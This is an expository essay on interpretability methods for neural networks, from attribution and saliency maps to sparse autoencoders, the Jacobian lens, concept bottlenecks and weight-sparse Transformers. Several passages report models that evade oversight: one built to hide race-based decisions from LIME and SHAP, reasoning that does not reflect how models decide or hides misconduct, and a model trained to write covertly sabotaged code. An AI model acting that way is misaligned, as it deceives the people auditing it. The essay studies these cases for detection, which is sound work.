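Suppose an applicant's income is 0, and one model's output rises as income passes through 0 but bends so that it equals 0 at incomes of −1 and 1. A second model is the mirror image, so its output falls as income passes through 0. The applicant's income has an attribution of 0 under both models, although a small raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt under the second. If the outputs at −1 and 1 are lowered to −1 in both models, the attributions rise to 1, even though neither model has changed near the applicant's income.

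Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this construction to models with many inputs. A neural network of moderate size can easily contain the extra bends, so for any two ways a model might behave near an applicant, there are models that behave in those ways and have identical attributions. If a person sees only the attribution, no method of telling the two behaviors apart will do better than random guessing on every such model.

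Explanation methods might work better on real networks than on the ones in the proof, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular data sets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three sets of small images. For 20 test examples per data set, they asked whether raising a given input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They got the true answers by changing the input in 20 small steps and running the network each time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

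A simple alternative is to query the network directly, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers in the same experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a classifier by more than 1%. The guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Still, it is hard to justify using SHAP instead for a question about a few inputs. Shapley values remain reasonable for their original purpose of dividing a total.

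Attribution methods have another weakness. LIME and SHAP, for example, test a model on artificial inputs that often look unlike any real case. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that could tell the two apart. It based its decisions on race for real people and on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs, so the explanations tended to point to the harmless feature. Ordinary networks, built without intent to deceive, also have to extrapolate when a method blanks out words or pixels in a way that never occurred in training, and the explanation then partly describes how they extrapolate.

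### Maps that barely depend on the network

For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance. People tend to trust a map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether that trust is justified. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, randomising the weights should change it beyond recognition.

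| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output for each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Slopes at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Slopes, with negative values removed on the way back through the layers | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |
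| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Slopes multiplied by pixel values (or their distance from a baseline) | Signs become scrambled, but the bird stays visible for many blocks |

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

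Multiplying the slope by the input explains some of this. The background of a handwritten digit is black, which the computer stores as 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the slope, and the outline of the digit remains visible with any set of weights. The architecture also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues showed that the maps for a simple one-layer convolutional network mostly trace edges, and they obtained very similar pictures from an edge detector, a program that uses no neural network.

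Not every method fails. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised all the weights of a small network for synthetic images, and the maps from every method it compared broke down, as they should. But passing this test only shows that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still assign the wrong importance to every pixel.

### Rudin's dilemma

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high, as in bail or medical decisions, and use interpretable models instead, which she maintained need not be less accurate. If a simple explanation always agreed with the black box, it could replace the black box. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about those cases, and the person relying on it does not know which ones they are.

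The rules Towell and Shavlik extracted from their promoter network fit this description well, because they rarely reproduced the network's mistakes, the cases that most needed explaining.

Rudin's argument is strong against any explanation that stands in for the whole model, but weaker against partial statements, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. The statement "The cost of driving does not affect the utility of the bus" is true of every trained version of the divided travel network, though nobody could predict a single journey from it. A hospital whose X-ray classifier relies on a watermark needs to know this, and could act on it without understanding anything else about the network. Rudin's opponents still have to show that their partial statements are true, and the saliency tests suggest that people are unlikely to be able to judge this by looking.

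Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can give readers a partial view of how they reach the answer. The model takes the written steps as input for what follows, so they can affect the result, but they leave out whatever the model computes without writing it down. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites several studies in which the stated reasoning did not match how a model arrived at its answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that misconduct was harder to detect by reading GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than by reading that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

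### Information that is present and information that matters

Researchers can also examine a network's hidden values. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those values. If it succeeds, the values contain that information, but the network may not use it. In the counting network for the staircase lamp, the two hidden units have the same values whichever switch is up, so no probe can tell the switches apart. Adding a third hidden unit that copies the first switch, with an output weight of 0, lets a probe identify the switch perfectly without changing the network's output. Guide Labs adds that probes have recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations.

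A probe can only look for something that the researcher has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to remove that limitation. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model represents more features than it has units and stores them in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder takes the hidden values h at some layer and computes

z = max(0, Wh + b)
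reconstruction = Dz

where z has many more entries than h. This is sparse coding again, with hidden values as the signal, so training keeps most entries of z at zero. Researchers then collect the texts that make a given entry large and give it a name. One such entry, in a model from the AI company Anthropic, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues repeated the randomised-weight test for this method. They trained sparse autoencoders on Transformers with random weights, and an automated procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Text itself has structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to find and name. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that the network learned the feature. Guide Labs also cites 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues,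 who kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. Their random versions matched fully trained ones on two standard measures. Guide Labs has an interest in such results because it sells a competing approach, but anyone who wants to rely on the features still needs to address them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more sceptical of sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after trying to use them to detect requests with harmful intent, including kinds that differed from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This was a fair test of their usefulness for monitoring, but not for discovery, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples, conditions that favour probes.

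### Changing values inside the network

The best way to find out whether a network uses an internal value is to change that value and see whether the output changes. With both switches up, the lamp network's second hidden unit has the value 1 and the output is 0. Forcing that unit to 0 changes the output to 2, which confirms that the unit was cancelling the count. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) regards such causal interventions as more faithful than attributions or probes. But each experiment yields one small fact, and researchers have difficulty combining thousands of these into an account of the whole model. Interventions also may not identify which algorithm a network uses, since two different algorithms passed the same interventions in the case of Méloux and colleagues.

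Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in March 2025 to do some of the combining. Its researchers build a substitute for a language model in which sparse features replace the feed-forward layers. For one prompt, they graph the features that influenced each other in producing the answer, then test the graph by changing the corresponding values in the original model. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

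The substitute only approximates the original, and the graph does not explain why attention layers attend to particular positions. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight for only a minority of the prompts they tried.

### A lens for unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) makes the strongest recent case for post-hoc methods. After the last layer of a Transformer, a table of weights W turns the vector at each position into a score for each word in the vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, applies W to the vector at an earlier layer, but it works badly in the early and middle layers because the vector is not yet in its final form.

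The new method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this. The researchers measure how a small change to the vector h at a middle layer would alter the final vector, at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h
word scores = W × J × h (with a rescaling step before W)

The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one sentence. Each word then has a direction in the middle layer, and the highest-scoring words form a readable list.

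For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions. If these were 5 and 1, for example, they would change them to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the vector alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions like this, swaps led to the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

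A sceptic could object that the "ant" direction might simply contain some "6". In that case, swapping the animals should work at the same depth as swapping the answers, but it took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. Another possibility is that the model stores the animal or country in many places, and that the lens has found only one of them. To check this, the researchers estimated how the model represents a concept such as China without using the lens, by averaging the vectors from many prompts that imply it. They divided this representation into a part that they could build from at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held only 10 to 15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately, on 90 questions:

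| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions | 60 |
| The lens part of the representation | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6 |

So a small part of the representation carried most of the effect on these questions, but not on every task. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's representation of a Spanish passage, the model named a French author but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that suppressing the strongest lens directions left the model able to write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but reduced its multi-step reasoning to almost nothing.

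The lens also detected things that the output did not show. Anthropic had trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code, and on ordinary programming requests the lens's list of words at the start of the model's replies included "secretly" and "fraud". Those words were easy to interpret because the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do. Outside researchers have begun to try the method, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

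The paper calls the lens an imperfect tool. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The patterns it can identify account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's hidden values, and swaps involving number words often failed. It also describes everything in single items from the model's vocabulary. When the model was given a protein's raw sequence, the lens produced the name of the protein's function, which biologists already had. Regularities without names would be much harder to find this way, and a scientist hoping to go beyond existing theory would most like to see those.

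Guide Labs attributes the failures of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards only good predictions and so does not push a network to develop parts that people can read. The Jacobian lens is evidence against the strong form of this claim, because it found structure that nobody designed, and the researchers could often predict what would happen when they changed that structure. Guide Labs also objects that two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so an explanation of one may not apply to its successor. Anthropic found similar results in three models of different sizes, which is encouraging, though all three belong to the same family. Researchers still have no comparable description of most of what happens inside these models.

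## The case for readable components without a domain theory

A designer without a theory of the domain can still decide what form the computation must take. The designer might require that each input add a separate amount to the output, that every prediction pass through concepts people have named, or that each unit have only a few connections. These requirements rest on assumptions about what people can read rather than on knowledge of the domain. Supporters hope that the network can then learn whatever the data contain in a form that people can inspect.

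Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The spare hidden unit that copied the first lamp switch fails this test because its output weight is 0. But a unit with an output weight of 0.001 passes even if other units produce nearly all of the output, so a reader also needs to know how much of the output the readable parts account for.

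### Many models that fit equally well

Such requirements would be hard to justify if they always made a model less accurate. Rudin's main reason for thinking they don't is that many different models can perform about equally well on the same task, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. This happens because data are finite and noisy, so they rarely single out one model. The Rashomon set for a task contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the lowest achievable. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

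Her 2019 paper gives the example of a program that searched for short lists of rules to predict whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. One list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula.

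It is a conjecture that when many accurate models exist, one of them is simple. In the lamp network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it leaves every output unchanged. Other factors work too, so there are infinitely many accurate networks, none of them easier to read than the first. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) identifies conditions under which a large Rashomon set does contain simpler models. But the paper's experiments, like the example from Florida, relied largely on tables whose columns already mean something, which a single pixel does not. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about everyday objects, there may be no short model of photographs, though a long one with readable parts might still exist.

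### Adding up separate parts

An additive model computes

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each function takes a single input. In a neural additive model, each function is a small network. Nobody has to read its weights, because a plot of its output against its one input shows everything it does.

The price is that the inputs cannot interact. For any additive model of two switches,

F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) = F(0, 1) + F(1, 0)

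because both sides add up the same terms. The staircase lamp would need 0 + 0 = 1 + 1, so no additive network can predict it, however large its parts.

Gao and colleagues describe extensions that add functions of two inputs. These can represent the lamp, and also the bank's formula 2x + 4y + 4xy, where the 4 extra points for having both a job and savings get a term of their own. The size of each term still depends on a convention. The same formula equals

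(−1 + 4x + 6y) + (1 − 2x − 2y + 4xy)

in which the separate term for the job is worth 4 points instead of 2. Both versions give exactly the right score, but a reader has to know which convention the designer chose.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) showed how useful separate terms can be. Its additive model of pneumonia patients, with terms for single features and some pairs of features, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors could explain that this was because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those with asthma. The problem was visible in a single term, which people could edit.

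Kolmogorov–Arnold networks stack sums of one-input functions in layers, so people can plot every connection as a curve. But the number of curves grows quickly, and Gao and colleagues cite work in which larger versions were slow, trained unreliably and performed worse than standard networks.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Additive models suit inputs that people already understand, such as age or blood pressure, but a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel of an X-ray. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore divided the network in two. The first part estimates concepts that experts have chosen, such as bone spurs or a narrowing of the joint. These concepts form the bottleneck, and the second part predicts the diagnosis from them alone, in the simplest case by a weighted sum.

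Training requires examples that have both concept labels and correct answers, and it uses two losses:

total loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

Designers can train both parts together on this total, with λ setting the importance of the concepts. Joint training can distort a concept if that improves the answer. To prevent this, designers can train the parts separately and give the second part the correct concept labels.

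The networks with a bottleneck predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays about as well as a network without one. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck network misidentified about 20%, compared with about 18% for an ordinary network.

People can also correct a concept and see the answer change. Suppose the severity grade is 2 × narrowing + 1 × spurs, and the network estimates 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs, which gives 1.3. A radiologist who sees clear narrowing can replace the 0.2 with 1, which raises the grade to 2.9. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's estimates with the recorded labels, and accuracy improved substantially. This is a best case, because a doctor at work has no recorded labels to consult and needs time to check each concept.

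A strict bottleneck discards everything that the concept list omits. If two species match on every listed attribute, the second part cannot tell them apart. Designers often add a side channel that carries other information directly to the second part. This restores accuracy but also lets the network bypass the readable concepts.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs, applies the concept bottleneck to general text. Experts could not have labelled 1.5 trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs used other AI models. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, a program grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the language model named each cluster that was coherent enough. Merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. Nearly all of them are topics, and about 80 describe tone. A smaller model then marked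 which concepts occur in each passage of the training text.

In a small study, people saw only the words most characteristic of a concept's passages and judged whether those words formed a recognisable idea. The words did so in 55% of the judgements and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. People then rated possible names for the concept without knowing who or what had written them. Automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, but the study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it doesn't show that a concept inside the model responds to those passages.

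Steerling-8B fills in masked words in blocks instead of writing strictly one word at a time. Just before the final table W turns the hidden vector h at each position into word scores, a concept module splits that vector:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, and each weight, between 0 and 1, measures how active its concept is. The second part, u, is a similar sum for concepts the model learns without labels. Guide Labs' announcement post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), reports about 100,000 of them. These concepts resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder but are part of the model from the start. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

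Since W is linear, each part of h adds its own amount to a word's score. The table shows an invented case in which h has two entries, 2.4 and 1.0.

| Part of h | Vector | Score for "risk", W = (1, 2) | Score for "holiday", W = (0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept "investing": 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Named concept "warning": 0.5 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Discovered concept: 0.4 × (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | −0.2 |
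| Residual | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | (2.4, 1.0) | 4.4 | 0.2 |

The split is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual as h minus the other parts. The parts would therefore add up to h whatever vectors stood for the concepts. Someone could split an ordinary Transformer's hidden vector just as exactly using random vectors, even though the resulting parts would mean nothing.

Training has to make the split informative. Guide Labs adds a concept loss to the usual loss for predicting words, which rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss combines the activations at all positions into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. Two further losses train the discovered concepts to represent what the named ones leave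 out and to overlap with them as little as possible. Training also drops the residual at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

The explanation is exact only for the final linear step. In the example, a reader learns that "investing" added 1.8 to the score for "risk", but not why the Transformer set the activation of "investing" to 0.9. All the attention and feed-forward layers come before the concept module, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand them.

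The residual also complicates the test that a readable part must affect the output. If someone halves the activation of "investing" and the program recomputes the residual, the new residual offsets the change and every score stays the same. The edit has an effect only if the program holds the residual fixed. Guide Labs instead steers the model by adding the concept's vector to the hidden vectors in earlier layers. To suppress a concept, it subtracts that vector and also lowers the scores of the words that the concept makes more likely.

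The concept module accounts for 87.6% of the scores on held-out text by Guide Labs' measure, which compares the absolute sizes of the parts. The February post put the figure at over 84% and reported that removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks. These figures combine named and discovered concepts, so a high share can still depend heavily on concepts that nobody has named. In the table, for example, the module accounts for 91% of the score for "risk", but the named concepts account for only 64%.

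One objection to the labels is that they may not be causal. A concept could be active in passages about investing and still push the output towards unrelated words, because the concept loss rewards only detection. Guide Labs checked this by having a language model rate how well the words that each concept favours most fit its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. So the fit is usually reasonable but far from perfect. (Concepts can also carry information that their names do not mention, a problem for the next section.)

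Guide Labs also offers to trace an output to training data. The February post describes this as finding the data that drove the output. The June report says only that the system retrieves similar passages, not that they caused the output.

### What the concepts cost

To measure the effect on performance, Guide Labs trained ordinary next-word models, block-filling models like Steerling-8B, and versions of both with a concept module. It trained each of the four kinds at four compute budgets, using four to six model sizes per budget and giving the smaller models more text. Comparing the lowest loss at each budget shows how each kind of model improves with compute.

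Guide Labs concludes that the concepts impose a small, fixed offset and not a penalty that grows with scale. In its fits, the loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative power:

| Type of model | Power without concepts | Power with concepts | Drop in loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Block-filling | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

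Guide Labs does not expect models with concepts to eventually overtake ordinary ones, although these fits, taken literally, imply that they would. It suspects that the fixed list of concepts worsens the performance of the smallest models and makes the curves look too steep. The concept module accounts for about 89% of all weights at the smallest scale, 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The results are encouraging because the penalty shows no sign of growing, but they do not establish its size in a large model.

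Guide Labs also describes the experiment as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it plots for models with concepts differ by a factor of only about 30. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. Its loss was 2.72, against the 2.61 extrapolated from the small runs. The prediction was reasonably close, but measuring directly how much the concepts worsen performance would require an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, and the scaling comparison doesn't include one.

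Guide Labs reports that its own model, Steerling-8B, has an average benchmark score within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. In February, the company reported that Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, both from 2023, with less compute than either. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so these comparisons show that a model with a concept module can be competitive, but they don't rule out that the module lowers performance.

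Guide Labs also reports that its models become more interpretable as compute increases. All four of its measures improved, including the accuracy of concept detection and the share of the scores that comes from concepts. Two of the four depend on labels or ratings from other AI models, so they partly measure agreement between models.

### Deriving readable designs from symmetries

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose a way to derive such architectures from stated assumptions. It resembles the derivation of convolution from shifts, but the symmetries describe a reader instead of a domain. The reader has a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and needs three things from the model:

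- When a change makes an object rounder in the reader's judgement, the model's value for "round" must rise too.
- When a change leaves every concept as it was, the output must stay the same.
- The output must depend on the concepts in a form that the reader can follow.

The second requirement forces the output to be a function of the concepts alone. For the third, suppose that the reader can follow straight lines. A straight line passes through the average of its values on either side of any point:

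f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

For f(c) = c², the right-hand side is c² + δ², so the square does not satisfy the equation. The continuous functions that satisfy it for every δ have the form ac + b. Combining the requirements gives a concept bottleneck followed by a weighted sum, a design that Koh and colleagues had already reached without the derivation. But the theory makes its assumptions explicit, so a designer with a different reader in mind can change them and derive a different design.

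Barbiero and colleagues claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They propose a residual that cannot interfere with the concepts. They train the concept part on its own loss, as if the residual did not exist, and train the residual to correct the concept part's errors. Training also discourages the residual from changing the effect of editing a concept.

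They tested this on small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured how well the models predicted text, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Effect of editing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | More than 10 times the ordinary model's | Reference level |
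| Unrestricted residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the reference |
| Design like Steerling-8B | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Weakest of the four |
| Isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About two thirds of the reference |

The isolated residual is an improvement, but the trade-off remains, and people still have to choose between two versions of the same network. With the residual switched off, the output depends only on named concepts, and the perplexity is about as poor as the strict bottleneck's. With it switched on, the model predicts well, but it does so using information outside the named concepts. The abstract describes the models as matching opaque ones, but in the results a residual closes most of the gap, not all of it.

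The Steerling-like design's low score should be read with some caution because the researchers edited it differently from the other models. They added vectors in its early layers, as Guide Labs does, but changed concept activations in the others. In another test, suppressing a group of concepts in the Steerling-like model reduced the probability of the associated words to nearly zero, the sharpest contrast of any model.

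Barbiero and colleagues also tested the released Steerling-8B. They measured whether small changes that affect its final hidden vector also affect its named concepts, excluding the discovered ones. The 500 or so most active named concepts captured nearly all of these changes. By the same kind of measure, the written reasoning of another language model, Qwen2.5, captured little of what that model's predictions depended on.

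This is useful support from outside the company because it concerns only the named concepts. But 500 values calculated from one hidden vector can together contain much of the information in that vector, whatever they are called, so the test does not show that the names are right. A person also cannot inspect 500 concepts for every word, and predictions became worse when the researchers kept only the 16 most active.

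Labels that come from AI models are another weak point. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit with increasing amounts of red and had three vision-language models compare them in pairs. The models disagreed in most cases, and two of them sometimes gave a different answer when the images were swapped. But for one of these two, Moondream2, the researchers could rank every pair correctly by matching each image to the nearest of a series of reference images in the model's internal representation. A model's answers can therefore misapply a concept even when its internal representation contains the correct meaning.

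### Few connections instead of named concepts

Another approach needs no labels. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small Transformers on Python code and forced nearly all their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Having so few connections per unit makes it harder for the network to spread one feature over many units.

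The OpenAI team then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest part of the network that could still perform it to a set standard. The procedure removed units by fixing each one at its average value, so that it could no longer respond to the input. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

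In the circuit for quotation marks, one unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. These few connections performed the task on their own, and removing them made the network fail at it.

Another circuit let the team predict a mistake. A model decided how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

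The OpenAI team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, a far larger increase than Guide Labs reports. Making the models larger improved the balance between ability and circuit size, but the team had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team also obtained preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which might let researchers explain the ordinary model without replacing it.

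Barbiero and colleagues object that sparse weights restrict how a model computes but not what its parts mean. People still have to work out those meanings after training, so the method makes post-hoc analysis easier but doesn't replace it. In the quotation-mark task, researchers could recognise what each unit did because they already knew how a program might solve the task. No such solution is known for most of what a language model does.

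## The case for letting the network learn the structure

Some researchers think designers should choose a general-purpose architecture, supply plenty of data and computation, and let training find the structure, even when they know a solution they could build in. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made the best-known argument for this view.

### Sutton's lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, drew his lesson from 70 years of AI research, during which computation became exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge, which works over the few years of a project. Soon afterwards, far more computation becomes available, and general methods that can use it, which Sutton identifies as search and learning, overtake the program with the added knowledge. He grants that knowledge and computation need not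 conflict in principle, but thinks that in practice researchers who work on one neglect the other, and that added knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation less useful.

In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed a similar course about 20 years later, with programs that used learning from self-play as well as search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's view, the knowledge helps at first each time, but progress levels off and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach.

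Richard Sutton advises building in only the methods by which a program can find structure for itself. He wants AI agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and he lists symmetries among the things to leave out. Yet he credits the success of modern computer vision to networks that use convolution and certain invariances, which are built-in symmetries.

These arguments concern performance. Sutton does not claim that people can understand the winning programs. If anything, he expects that they can't, since he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Lillicrap and Kording similarly conjecture that a trained network may have no short description. Someone could accept all of Sutton's lesson and still choose a less accurate network because people need to understand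 it.

His examples are also historical cases rather than controlled comparisons. The 1997 chess program, for instance, had special hardware as well as a simpler approach. The winning systems also contained more human knowledge than their reputation suggests. DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, the best-known case, as having mastered Go without human knowledge beyond the rules. Swanepoel and Malan (2019), in *Towards a visual framework for the incorporation of knowledge*, report that Gary Marcus objected, pointing out that its designers had supplied a carefully constructed tree search, convolutional layers, and a procedure for sampling rotations and reflections of the board. Swanepoel and Malan add that such knowledge often goes unreported because it is built into routine choices, such as how to encode the data.

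This objection doesn't refute Sutton's argument, because AlphaGo Zero still relied on less knowledge of Go than its predecessor, which had learned from recorded games, and played better. But it does shift the dispute to how much domain knowledge to build in, and where.

### Images and proteins

In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested whether image recognition needs convolution. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and passes them to a nearly standard Transformer. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels from the start, whereas a Vision Transformer has to learn which patches lie next to each other. When the team trained it on ImageNet alone, about 1.3 million pictures, it was less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When they pretrained it on 300 million pictures, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

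A later comparison complicates this apparent example of Sutton's pattern. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on a collection of about four billion images and found that they performed about as well as Vision Transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. The convolutional networks' built-in structure no longer gave them a clear advantage, but it had not limited their performance either. Some of the Vision Transformer's early lead may therefore have come from using more data and computation.

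Protein folding is the other famous example. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, ended in a structure module that was equivariant, meaning that rotating the whole protein rotated the prediction with it. The module represented each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. In AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, DeepMind replaced it with a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The new module works on plain coordinates, has no built-in equivariance, and learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) count AlphaFold 3 among the influential recent models whose designers found no benefit in equivariant architectures.

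DeepMind did keep some domain knowledge, however. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimpleFold* that AlphaFold 3 retains the pair representations and triangle updates of its predecessor. For every pair of amino acids, the network stores a vector describing their relation, and it revises that vector using information about third amino acids. This helps because distances constrain one another. If A is 3 units from B and B is 4 units from C, then A and C can be at most 7 units apart. DeepMind also made the change partly for flexibility, since AlphaFold 3 had to handle DNA, drugs and other molecules that a description in terms of amino acids does not fit. The redesign therefore shows that this program did not need one built-in symmetry, which is a narrower point than Sutton's.

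Randomly rotating the proteins in the training data is a form of data augmentation. It moves domain theory from the architecture into the training data, because the designer still has to know that a rotated protein is the same protein. Without a theory of the domain, a designer would not know which transformations to apply.

### Symmetry that training finds

In 2022, Nate Gruver and colleagues measured how well hundreds of trained image networks had learned translation symmetry. They calculated how fast a network's output starts to change as a picture begins to shift. For a classifier, the rate should be zero. If a shift of a tenth of a pixel lowers the score for "cat" from 5.00 to 4.98, the rate is 0.2 per pixel. Larger and more accurate networks tended to come closer to zero whatever their architecture, and some trained Transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks.

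That would be impossible if convolutional networks were exactly equivariant, but most are not. They also contain steps that shrink their maps, for example by keeping every second value. Such a step turns (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0), because it drops the position that holds the 1. If the 1 moves one place to the right, the result is (0, 1), which no shift of (0, 0) could produce. So a guarantee about one kind of layer may not hold for the whole network, and a designer has to check every step.

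In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) looked for learned structure in chemistry. They trained a network with the architecture of the language model LLaMA2 to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from its atoms and their coordinates. Most networks for this task pass information only between atoms within a fixed distance of each other, but this one could compare every pair of atoms from the start.

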